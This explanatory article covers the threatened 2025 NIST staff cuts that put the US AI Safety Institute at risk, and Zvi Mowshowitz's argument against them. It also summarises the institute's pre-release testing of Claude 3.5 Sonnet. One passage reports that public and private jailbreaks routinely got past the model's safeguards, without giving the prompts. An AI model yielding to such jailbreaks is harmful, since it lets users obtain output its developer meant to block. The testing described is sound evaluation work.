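# The threatened cuts to the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #104"

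## The US AI Safety Institute and its staff before February 2025

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a federal office that tested advanced AI models, sometimes before their developers released them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Commerce Department. In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was about to dismiss around 500 recently hired staff, including nearly everyone at US AISI.

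Zvi Mowshowitz led "AI #104: American State Capacity on the Brink" with those reports. Mowshowitz is an American writer and a former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player. He publishes a long weekly roundup of AI news and argument on his blog and on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. "State capacity" is a government's practical ability to do what it sets out to do, which includes having staff who understand the subject.

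### A small office in an old agency

NIST is more than 120 years old, and its usual work is measurement, including standards, test methods and technical guidelines. In early 2024 it had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to VentureBeat, but it had a reputation for being short of money.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Within days his administration announced US AISI, around the time of an international AI safety summit in Britain where the British government launched its own institute. No act of Congress created the American office, so a later president could close it without asking Congress. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser in Biden's White House, became its director in February 2024, and NIST (2024) presented her alongside Elham Tabassi, the agency's chief AI adviser. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina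 Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* later listed technical appointments. The best known appointee was Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers.

The institute had little money from the start. A bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million to set it up, and Congress gave NIST up to that amount, but FedScoop reported that NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12% at the same time. In July 2024 the General Services Administration, which houses a federal fund for modernising government technology, announced another $10 million (GSA, 2024). By comparison, the British government had put £100 million into the task force that became its institute. If each specialist costs roughly $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers about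 forty people for a year, excluding computing costs.

US AISI also had no regulatory power. It could not order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. Dean Ball, a policy writer who thought Biden's idea of AI safety "hopelessly broad", wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that he worried much less about the office because it could not regulate.

The institute worked with companies by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, research evaluation methods with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. More than 200 companies and organisations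 joined a looser consortium that helped with guidelines. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta among the companies that signed up to help, and noted that Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024 the two institutes used their access to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. They published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a long technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). They examined how much the model could help with biological research, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards withstood attempts to get around them. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

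Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that uses software tools over a series of steps. The testers sent the model a task and a list of its tools. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The testing software turned the action into a command, ran it in a sealed-off virtual environment, and returned the output to the model for the next step. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first tried this setup on practice tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts or tools that were causing the model problems. Without these fixes, the tests would have understated what a patient user could get the model to do.

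On the hacking tasks below, a task counted as solved if the model managed it in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (1–3 years' experience) | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
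| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US AISI | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps come down to a single task. On the public hacking challenges, scores of 32.5% and 35% mean 13 and 14 solved tasks, and at apprentice level the counts are five and four. A one-task difference is weak evidence of which model was the better hacker, and the institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The harder tasks are better evidence of that generation's limits, because every model failed three that reviewers had rated at practitioner level (three to ten years in the field) or above.

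For biology, US AISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory problems that includes scores from PhD-level experts. Sonnet did much worse than the experts at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting lab protocols and reading scientific figures, and roughly matched them at reading tables. It slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only after US AISI gave it a programming environment with biology software. The same tools made no clear difference on the cloning questions. Whether a model scored above or below experts could therefore depend on the tools it was given, which is a good reason to have testers who know both biology and AI. UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings.

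The least favorable finding concerned the safeguards. US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI also routinely got past the safeguards, using both public and private methods. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models, so the problem was not unique to Anthropic.

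The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but the decision to release was Anthropic's alone. The institutes had tested a narrow set of abilities for a limited time, and they attached a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release.

### Why some tests need a government

A private group could have done much of this testing. LAB-Bench was public, and so were US AISI's hacking challenges and jailbreaks. The biology questions covered ordinary research skills, not biological weapons.

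The case for a government tester is much stronger where the right answers are secret. If a model suggests a step in designing a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know how such weapons work to judge whether the step would work. US law restricts that knowledge to people with clearance, so an AI company cannot simply hire someone to write the correct answers.

In October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024) divided this work among agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to build classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, got nuclear and radiological risks. Several departments and US AISI had to draw up a plan for classified chemical and biological tests. US AISI led the voluntary, unclassified testing and served as the government's main contact with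 AI developers. Other agencies had to send it their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and US AISI was to tell a developer if its model could seriously endanger the public. Biden also gave US AISI 180 days, until late April 2025, to try to test at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before release and to write guidance for developers on testing their own models.

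A month later, US AISI began chairing a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as coming from the Defense Department and the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together on new tests and risk assessments in areas from nuclear security to critical infrastructure.

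This complicates the argument that only US AISI could do the job. Other agencies handled the most secret work, and they would have kept their laboratories and cleared staff if US AISI had closed. The government would have lost the office that dealt with the companies, ran the unclassified tests and gathered everybody's results in one place. That would have been a real loss, but the government would still have had some knowledge of AI risk.

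### Why the staff were easy to dismiss

New federal employees start on probation. The Partnership for Public Service calls this a "job tryout" in *Your rights as a probationary employee*, and someone who changes agency or role may have to start it again. Probation usually lasts one or two years and also applies to new supervisors and managers, according to *Federal Workforce* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office.

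Federal employees can generally appeal a dismissal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board once they have completed probation, but most cannot do so before then. Before 2025, an agency still had to consider whether a probationary employee's performance or conduct was unsatisfactory before dismissing them, but employees who could not appeal had difficulty enforcing this requirement.

This mattered so much at US AISI because the office was new, having got its first director only in February 2024. In the competitive service, the ordinary civil service with open hiring, employees generally could not appeal a dismissal until they had served a year. In the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the usual hiring rules, they had to serve two years, longer than US AISI had existed. A specialist who moved from another agency could also be back on probation. Ball wrote that "virtually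 all" of the institute's staff were probationary. Meyer pointed out that NIST's CHIPS staff, who ran the federal subsidy programme for semiconductor manufacturing, were in much the same position.

The threat to these people began on 20 January 2025, Donald Trump's first day back in office. Ezell (2025), acting director of the federal government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sent *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details* to the heads of all agencies. He gave them until 24 January to send OPM a list of every probationary employee, and told them to "promptly determine whether those employees should be retained". He reminded them that these employees had no right of appeal, and described probation as a way to "manage staffing levels" as well as to judge performance, though he did not order any firings. An agency head under orders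 to save money would probably use this guidance to fire probationary employees.

The pressure to save money came largely from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative under Elon Musk that Trump created the same day. Formal federal layoffs are slow, partly because agencies have to give notice and weigh factors such as seniority. Dismissing probationary staff was quicker, but it was a crude way to choose whom to dismiss because it went by length of service and ignored what people did. As Ball observed, probationary staff tend to be young and to work on newer priorities such as AI, so cutting them across the government would fall hardest on offices that had only just started hiring.

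### The politics by mid-February

Trump had also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which left US AISI in place but without the policy behind it. Kelly announced her departure on 5 February. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that the new administration's plans for the institute were unclear. In her farewell post, Kelly called its future "bright" and wrote that no other group in the federal government could match its technical skill, though she was not a neutral judge. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head to defend the institute.

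The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The administration cancelled plans for Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including US AISI representatives, to attend, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included advisers from the White House science office. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Days later, the British government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and disinformation.

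The word "safety" also hurt the American office's reputation. Ball wrote that many people in Washington believed US AISI was trying to make AI "woke" or to censor it, although he knew of nothing it had published that fitted the description. The suspicion had some basis, because Biden's October memorandum had asked that the voluntary tests also cover discrimination and bias where appropriate. But the Sonnet test had no section on either.

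Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, sounded less hostile than some others in the new administration. He would oversee NIST, and at his confirmation hearing in late January he praised the agency's scientists and said that they "understand AI technology". He wanted the United States to set light-touch AI standards that the rest of the world would follow, as it had done in cybersecurity. The Senate had not yet confirmed him when Vance spoke in Paris.

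## The reported firings and the argument of AI #104, 19 to 27 February 2025

The Senate confirmed Lutnick as commerce secretary on 18 February. The next day two news organisations reported that NIST, which is part of his department, was preparing to fire its probationary staff. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* put the number at 497, including 74 postdocs, and said the cuts would leave US AISI "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious, giving the figure as "as many as roughly 500" and saying that US AISI staff "could also face cuts". Some employees had received verbal notices that Wednesday, but some of Bloomberg's sources said the number of firings was not final. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and both described a plan that there still seemed to be time to change.

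NIST had about 3,400 employees, so 497 people were about 15% of the agency. But the newest offices stood to lose a far larger share. About 10% of federal civilian employees had less than a year's service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Government Payroll Purge Expands to Probationary Workers*. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that "virtually all" of US AISI's staff were probationary.

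| Group | Share at risk |
|---|---|
| Federal civilian workforce | about 10% (under one year's service) |
| NIST as a whole | about 15% |
| CHIPS staff working on manufacturing incentives | 57% |
| CHIPS staff working on research and development | 67% |
| US AISI | "virtually all" |

The cut could end US AISI, even though a manager looking only at the NIST total would see it as painful but survivable for the agency.

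### The argument

AI #104 came out on 20 February. Most of it has nothing to do with NIST. It covers chatbot updates, DeepSeek, the Paris summit, a jailbreaking competition and polls on how much people trust AI, among many other things. Mowshowitz wrote about the firings in a few paragraphs at the top and again in a section called "Firing All 'Probationary' Federal Employees Is Completely Insane". His argument goes roughly like this:

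1. The Trump administration will not give up a little AI capability to get a lot of AI safety.
2. Even so, it should want to keep anything that is good for both.
3. US AISI is good for both. It helps companies run better voluntary tests, and it helps the government understand AI and use it.
4. So the administration should keep US AISI, by its own standards.
5. Firing people by hiring date does the opposite. AI moves so fast that most government employees working on it are new, so the government loses its AI expertise without anyone having decided that it should.

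Mowshowitz disagreed with the administration's position in the first step, but said he could understand it up to a point. His "red line" was preserving US AISI, "even with different leadership". He thought the administration was making a badly wrong tradeoff short of that line, but he saw eliminating the institute as destruction for its own sake.

This is a good argument to use with people who do not share his fears, because they can accept it without believing that AI might kill everyone. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, made a similar point in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), saying that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would need technical staff to carry it out.

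The first step is also a fair description of the administration. Vance had said much the same in Paris, and Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, quoted Trump's executive order, which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, also thought the firings would undermine this aim. He pointed out that in 2019 Trump himself had given NIST the job of developing AI standards, and that the agency's director from Trump's first term had asked Congress in December 2024 to invest substantially more in it.

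### How far US AISI served both aims

Mowshowitz called the institute "a pure win". It probably burdened AI companies very little, since it could not delay a release and the companies had volunteered to work with it. In AI #105, a week later, he reported that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, was saddened that US AISI might lose capacity and thought American companies would lose government expertise. Mowshowitz read this as diplomacy from someone who wanted to scream that "the house is on fire". Clark was not neutral, because Anthropic already worked with the institute. Still, a company that wants the government to test its models probably doesn't find the testing much of a burden. Clark later asked for a law to make the office permanent, in written answers that U.S. Congress (2025) published after a June hearing.

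Supporters of the cuts could reply that cautious staff slow AI down even without formal powers. Frazier answered that NIST carries out policies that others set, so removing its technical staff would not change the country's priorities. That seems mostly right, although an office that publishes worrying test results could still lead lawmakers to regulate. Frazier thought the firings might lead to more regulation, because state legislators would see a weak federal government and pass their own AI laws.

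Mowshowitz was less convincing when he called US AISI "key to government actually being able to use AI". By November 2024 OpenAI had deals with the Treasury and NASA, and Anthropic was making Claude available to intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The institute could help agencies judge AI products, but agencies could buy them without waiting for its help.

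### Whether test results persuade anyone

Elsewhere in the post, Mowshowitz doubted the usefulness of some benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which is in some tension with his defence of a testing office. Scale AI and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had just released EnigmaEval, a benchmark made of long reasoning puzzles. Models scored under 10% on the easier puzzles and zero on the hard ones. Mowshowitz was not sure that building it had helped. He was losing faith in such benchmarks because they did not convince policymakers "at all", so a high score would not lead anyone to act.

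He was commenting on an argument between Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Jim Babcock, which is preserved in a thread under the post, *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* Elmore argued that people had been wrong to hope test results would shock lawmakers into action. She said most people know too little about frontier AI to see what a scientific finding implies, so findings have to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Babcock replied that evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) are also for experts, who need to know the current situation. A reader in the thread mostly agreed with Elmore on policy, but thought tests could still help researchers work out when AI will be able to do safety research and which dangerous abilities a model lacks.

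Babcock's reply largely explains why US AISI is worth fighting hard for even if Elmore is right. When US AISI and its British counterpart found that jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they told Anthropic before the release. Anthropic could use that information whether or not any senator read the report. Specialists at the NSA or the Energy Department could use test results too. A public puzzle benchmark provides much less of this kind of useful information.

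But Mowshowitz also wanted the institute to help the government understand what was going on, which only matters if someone in government acts on what they learn. He granted in AI #105 that the case for evaluations depends on policymakers thinking through the consequences of their choices, and on better information leading to better decisions. Later events suggest that policymakers respond more to dramatic demonstrations than to evaluation scores. In May 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the administration was being dragged "kicking and screaming" into accepting that catastrophic risks were real, after a cybersecurity scare over an AI model called Mythos.

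### Classified testing

Mowshowitz also wrongly called US AISI "the only way" for the government to test AI safety where classified information was involved. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that manages the nuclear arsenal, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, four months before US AISI signed its agreement with Anthropic. NNSA experts tried to get the model to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run through February 2025.

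Biden's October 2024 memorandum then made NNSA the lead tester for nuclear and radiological risks (Department of Energy, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024), while US AISI led the unclassified testing.

Mowshowitz was right that some of this testing needs a government, but NNSA could do that testing. Anthropic was still working with NNSA later in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

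In mid-February the Energy Department also dismissed up to 350 NNSA employees and then tried to get some of them back, according to the CBS and Associated Press reports quoted in MishTalk's *DOGE Makes Huge Mistake Firing Nuclear Workers, Now Seeks to Rehire Them*. Whether or not any of them tested AI models, this weakens the reply that other agencies could step in if US AISI closed. Mowshowitz could have made a better argument by dropping the claim that US AISI was the only route and saying instead that the same crude method was putting several routes at risk at once.

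### Choosing people by hiring date

The fifth step is the best part of the argument. Mowshowitz gave no figures for how many government AI workers were new, but Frazier noted that the Biden administration said it had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, in a recruitment drive that began with the executive order of October 2023. None of them could have had more than sixteen months in the job by February 2025, so many would still have been on probation. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) said that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risk had only recently left the private sector, because the government had only recently started serious work on AI safety.

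Even small cuts can do a lot of damage this way. Statecraft's *50 Thoughts on DOGE* described the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on advanced chips. The bureau lost about 15 of its roughly 500 people, or 3%, but in the newsletter's view, at least a handful of them were among the people best placed to keep powerful AI technology from reaching China.

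Frazier overstated the loss at NIST, though. He wrote of "500 AI experts" and compared them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. The 497 included staff from across NIST. Most were not AI experts, and many ran semiconductor subsidies. The loss of AI knowledge would still have been serious, because US AISI was small and specialised.

Mowshowitz's clearest example came from outside NIST, at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where the administration was also firing people who reviewed AI medical devices. The law still requires approval before a company can sell such a device, so having fewer reviewers makes the wait longer, even though someone who dislikes regulation might welcome the firings. To speed up approval, the government would have to change the rule or hire more reviewers.

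The example applies to the FDA but not to US AISI, because companies did not need the institute's permission to release their models. If it had closed, they could have released them just as soon, but the government would have known less about them.

### Whether anyone was out to get AI safety

Mowshowitz's "good news" was that the firings were "not personal". He thought Musk and DOGE hated the idea of the government having employees, including those who directed air traffic or monitored bird flu, and had no particular hatred of AI safety.

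The semiconductor cuts support Mowshowitz's argument. An administration that wanted to beat China at AI had good reason to keep people who were helping to build American chip factories. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports* took these cuts as evidence of idiocy rather than a clever plan. However, Lutnick had said that he would review Biden's chip programmes, so some of the cuts may have been deliberate. Musk also had a reason to leave the institute alone. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that his company xAI had signed an unannounced testing agreement with the institute under Biden.

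Some evidence points the other way. Frazier found the cuts at US AISI less surprising than those to the CHIPS staff because of what Vance had said in Paris. Statecraft wrote that the agencies facing layoffs were disproportionately those with a left-wing reputation. On 20 February Axios wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether the institute's staff were targeted for their work or because they were easy to fire.

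Mowshowitz was probably right that hiring dates were enough to explain how people got onto the list. Hostility to AI safety would matter more to whether anyone took them off it, because a commerce secretary who valued the institute could ask for an exception. The Center for AI Policy asked senior officials for such an exception.

### The case for the cuts

An OPM spokesperson defended the plan to fire everyone on probation by telling Bloomberg Government that probation continues the job application process and does not entitle anyone to a federal job. That is a reasonable account of probation's purpose, but job applicants expect an employer to look at their work, and the plan involves no such review.

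Statecraft, which studies how government works, made a better case, though with only low to medium confidence. It argued that the federal government finds it too hard both to fire bad employees and to hire good ones. DOGE was bringing in some talented technologists and modernising old computer systems, and some agencies might work better with fewer people and more automation. DOGE might also have been making the cuts first and planning to hire later. But so far it had only done the firing, and the newsletter thought that probationary staff were often the younger, more technically skilled people whom a reformer would want to keep. Rehiring AI specialists would also be hard, because private companies pay much more and the firings would have shown the specialists that government jobs were insecure.

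Some supporters of DOGE also had doubts. A writer at the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) worried that the "haphazard nature" of the firings would keep DOGE from getting the results it wanted. Two weeks later, Reason's *Mass Firings Aren't Meritocracy* (2025) found it odd that the administration had not pushed Congress for lasting structural changes.

Saving money is the weakest reason for the firings. The government spends $271 billion a year on its civilian employees, according to the Congressional Budget Office figure in Fortune (2025), and could fire all of them and still run a deficit of more than $1 trillion. If each of the 497 people at NIST cost $250,000 a year, a high estimate for a postdoc, firing them all would save about $124 million, or about 0.05% of the civilian payroll. US AISI's share would be far smaller.

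### Whether to make noise about it

Mowshowitz asked his readers to do whatever they could to stop the firings. He thought posting about them on Twitter could help, especially if the posts came from people who were not typical AI safety advocates.

Some of his readers on LessWrong thought this could backfire. One worried that the attention would provoke people who wanted the staff gone, and suggested that someone who knew Musk ask him not to do it. The same reader passed on second-hand advice from a US AISI employee, who believed the right people were already talking to each other and that it was better to do this in a "carefully controlled manner". Another person feared that support from people known for worrying about human extinction would make the institute "stick out as a safety thing that should be killed". The reader who shared these warnings thought the danger was real, but did not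 entirely trust that someone was dealing with the matter behind the scenes.

The two sides were closer than they look, since Mowshowitz also saw that it mattered who made the argument. Advocacy groups seem to have had similar worries. In MacKenzie's *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China" and did not mention catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Policy did discuss nuclear and biological risks, but it also appealed directly to Musk. He had bid $97 billion for OpenAI a week earlier and said he wanted to make it "safety-focused" again, so the group argued that DOGE should keep the government's own safety experts.

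In Congress, Representative Haley Stevens publicly attacked the cuts to the CHIPS staff. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had recently promised a bill to rename US AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, but his office declined to comment to Axios, as did the offices of the four senators who had led the Senate's bipartisan work on AI policy. They may have wanted to avoid a public fight, or they may have been working on the issue privately.

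By 4 March the institute had "so far been spared", and Axios credited congressional pushback, support from the tech industry and the staff's technical expertise. There was probably both public and private pressure, so this does not settle which worked better. But the fear that attention would doom the institute seems a little weaker, since it still existed after two weeks in the news.

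## How far the cuts went, March to June 2025

On Monday 3 March, NIST fired 73 probationary employees. That was about 15% of the 497 given in the February reports, and about 2% of NIST's workforce. Forty-two of them worked in the CHIPS offices, and Axios reported that none were technical staff. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Mar 3 2025* (2025), published the same day, still treated the plan for up to 500 layoffs as unresolved.

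The semiconductor programme was cut the most, though accounts differ on by how much. A fired employee quoted in Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) said two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone. That would fit the February forecast, but if the 42 people fired were two-thirds of the staff, there were only 63 to begin with. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) cited a Reuters report that 60 of the office's 140 employees, including its chief investment officer, had left within a week. That is 43%, and if the counts of 42 and 60 are both right, at least 18 of the 60 left without being fired. NIST kept some CHIPS employees because it was still paying out money to companies.

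### Whether US AISI lost anyone

NIST seems to have fired nobody, or almost nobody, at US AISI. Dean Ball wrote three days later that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* later described the institute as "narrowly dodging major DOGE cuts". Neither gave a headcount, so the 31 people NIST fired outside the CHIPS offices could have included an administrator at the institute. But the people who tested models were technical staff, and Axios reported that NIST had fired no technical staff.

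Firings were only a small part of NIST's losses, however. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used OPM data to show that more than 700 people left the agency during 2025. That was more than the February plan would have removed, although some would have left in any normal year. NIST shrank by 17%, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce as a whole. Only about 80 people took the government's deferred resignation offer, which let them quit and stay on salary for several months. The data showed no completed formal layoffs at NIST, and a hiring freeze made it hard to replace anyone.

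These totals cover the whole agency, and there is no public figure for how many of the 700 worked at US AISI. Elizabeth Kelly had already left as director, but Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, stayed on under Trump, judging by the OpenAI Foundation's later description of his government service there as "spanning two administrations".

The people who took buyouts were often long-serving staff rather than employees on probation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST's Computer Security Division, which had 95 federal employees in February, lost more than 20% of them to resignation and early retirement offers. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, who had been at NIST since 2004, left on 30 April, and two of the division's group leaders left in the same round. Mowshowitz had worried that the government would fire its newest experts. NIST mostly kept its new technical staff that spring but lost some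 of the veterans who knew how to turn research into standards that companies use.

### Why the larger cut did not happen

A change in OPM's instructions does not explain this, because NIST had already fired the 73 by the time OPM revised them. On 27 February William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. On 4 March OPM reissued Ezell's January memo, adding that it was "not directing agencies to take any specific performance-based actions" against probationary employees and that agencies made the final decisions.

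The revision also changed very little in practice. Agencies still had to list their probationary employees and decide promptly whether to keep them. OPM told reporters that it wanted to clear up "some public misinformation", according to CBS News. In a cover note, the CHCO Council, which represents the agencies' personnel chiefs, wrote that OPM "has not directed" such firings. But Alsup found on 13 March that OPM had directed the firings and had falsely blamed poor performance, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Judges Order Immediate Re-hiring of Fired Probationary Employees*. The government's lawyer had argued that political appointees at each agency made the decisions because they wanted to follow the administration's priorities.

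Alsup's first ruling is a better candidate because it came four days before the NIST firings, but it covered the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments and four smaller agencies, not Commerce. The fired employee quoted by Nextgov complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it". If the ruling had worried NIST's lawyers, they would probably have advised against firing anyone.

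The February list included 74 postdocs, as you would expect if someone had simply sorted the staff by hiring date. By 3 March the technical staff and some of the people paying out semiconductor money had come off the list, which suggests that someone had looked at what these employees did. Howard Lutnick is a plausible candidate, because he had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and had become commerce secretary less than two weeks earlier, but there is no direct evidence that he stepped in.

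The outside pressure that Axios credited may have helped too. House Democrats had written to the Commerce Department in the last week of February. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reports that several trade groups spoke up in the week after the firings. That was too late to affect the list, though they may have lobbied privately before then. The figure of 497 may also never have been final, since Bloomberg Government had described the plan as unsettled.

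### What the courts did for the 73

On 13 March a federal judge in Maryland ordered Commerce and other departments to temporarily reinstate the probationary staff they had fired. AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) listed NIST among the agencies covered. Commerce reinstated its fired staff on 17 March but put them on administrative leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025).

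On 1 April the judge issued a longer-lasting order, ruling that the agencies had not given state governments the required notice. An appeals court suspended it on 9 April, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees, Maryland v. U.S. Dept of Agriculture* (2025). The next day, Commerce sent a letter to fired workers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another of its agencies, moving their terminations back to the "original effective date". Boulder Reporting Lab's *NOAA workers in Boulder reinstated but its unclear for how long* (2025) quoted the letter. NIST's fired staff were in the same legal position and probably got the same letter. A court eventually found the government's mass probationary firings illegal, but it did not make agencies rehire many of the people affected.

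### Two other agencies

The FDA started calling its medical-device reviewers back on the night of 21 February, one day after Mowshowitz's post came out. A week earlier, it had told them that their "ability, knowledge and skills" did not fit its needs. Perrone (2025) reports in *FDA scrambles to rehire entire teams overseeing medical devices* that the agency then wrote that it was "so grateful to still have you". Mowshowitz had expected the government to lose AI expertise "across the board", but MedTech Dive reported that some of the returning staff worked on AI devices.

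The device industry's main lobbying group had warned that the firings would slow approvals, which was also Mowshowitz's point. Device companies also pay more than half of the review programme's $791 million budget through fees, so firing the reviewers saved taxpayers very little. But fee funding alone didn't protect jobs, since tobacco companies pay for all of the FDA's tobacco centre and Perrone found no sign that the agency was recalling the roughly 100 people it had fired there.

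At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, the damage lasted longer. On 18 February it fired about 170 people, some of them AI specialists, Nover reported in *Trump cuts come to the National Science Foundation*. About half were part-time experts on contract. NSF dismissed all its experts of this kind, which went beyond what the administration had demanded, according to Scientific American's *National Science Foundation Mass Firings Go Beyond Trump’s Orders, Sparking Outrage*. A Bloomberg investigation summarised in Mezha.Media's *Trump and Musk’s cuts could threaten AI research* found that NSF then postponed or cancelled many of the panels that assess grant applications, which delayed funding for some AI projects.

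After Alsup's February ruling, NSF's director ordered the probationary employees reinstated with back pay, but not the part-time experts. The reports don't make clear which group the AI specialists belonged to, so it is hard to know how many of them returned.

| Group | Fired in February | Recalled by early March |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reviewers and colleagues | about 180 to 240 | nearly all |
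| FDA tobacco staff | about 100 | no sign of recalls |
| NSF probationary employees | 86 | 84 |
| NSF part-time experts | 84 | not covered by the recall |

The phrase "nearly all" for device staff comes from a New York Times source quoted in KFF Health News' *Many Laid-Off FDA Workers Brought Back, While VA Fires 1,400 More*.

Mowshowitz was right that this way of choosing whom to cut would hit AI specialists the government needed. He was too pessimistic about whether anyone would fix it. The FDA reversed course after an industry complained, and NSF did after a judge ruled. But some device reviewers had already handed in their laptops and badges, and NSF still ended the year more than 30% smaller.

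### Ball's case for keeping the institute

US AISI had survived, but the administration still had to decide what to do with it. On 6 March, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional for keeping it. His argument was more persuasive because he was a critic of Biden's AI policy.

Ball argued that protecting people from biological attacks and large cyberattacks is one of a government's most basic jobs, and that to do it, the government has to know whether AI models make such attacks easier. He thought it was lazy to dismiss this as science fiction, and pointed to what the AI companies had just published. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Ball granted that the companies could be wrong or lying, but thought anyone who believed so had to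 explain why.

Ball said the institute had good technical staff and testing agreements with leading companies, and that it had no power to regulate them. If Trump closed it, the government would have to build the same capability somewhere else with almost no interruption. Ball guessed that this wouldn't be worth the effort, and he wanted the institute to get more money.

Someone could accept these risks and still see no need for US AISI, because the Energy Department was already testing models for nuclear risks and could perhaps have taken on the other tests. Ball gave no estimate of what a move would cost, but he was probably right that it would cost more than keeping the office. A new team would need new agreements with the companies, and specialists who lose a government job can easily find a better-paid one elsewhere. The FDA could undo its mistake because it called people back within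 days, but rebuilding a testing team a year later would be much harder.

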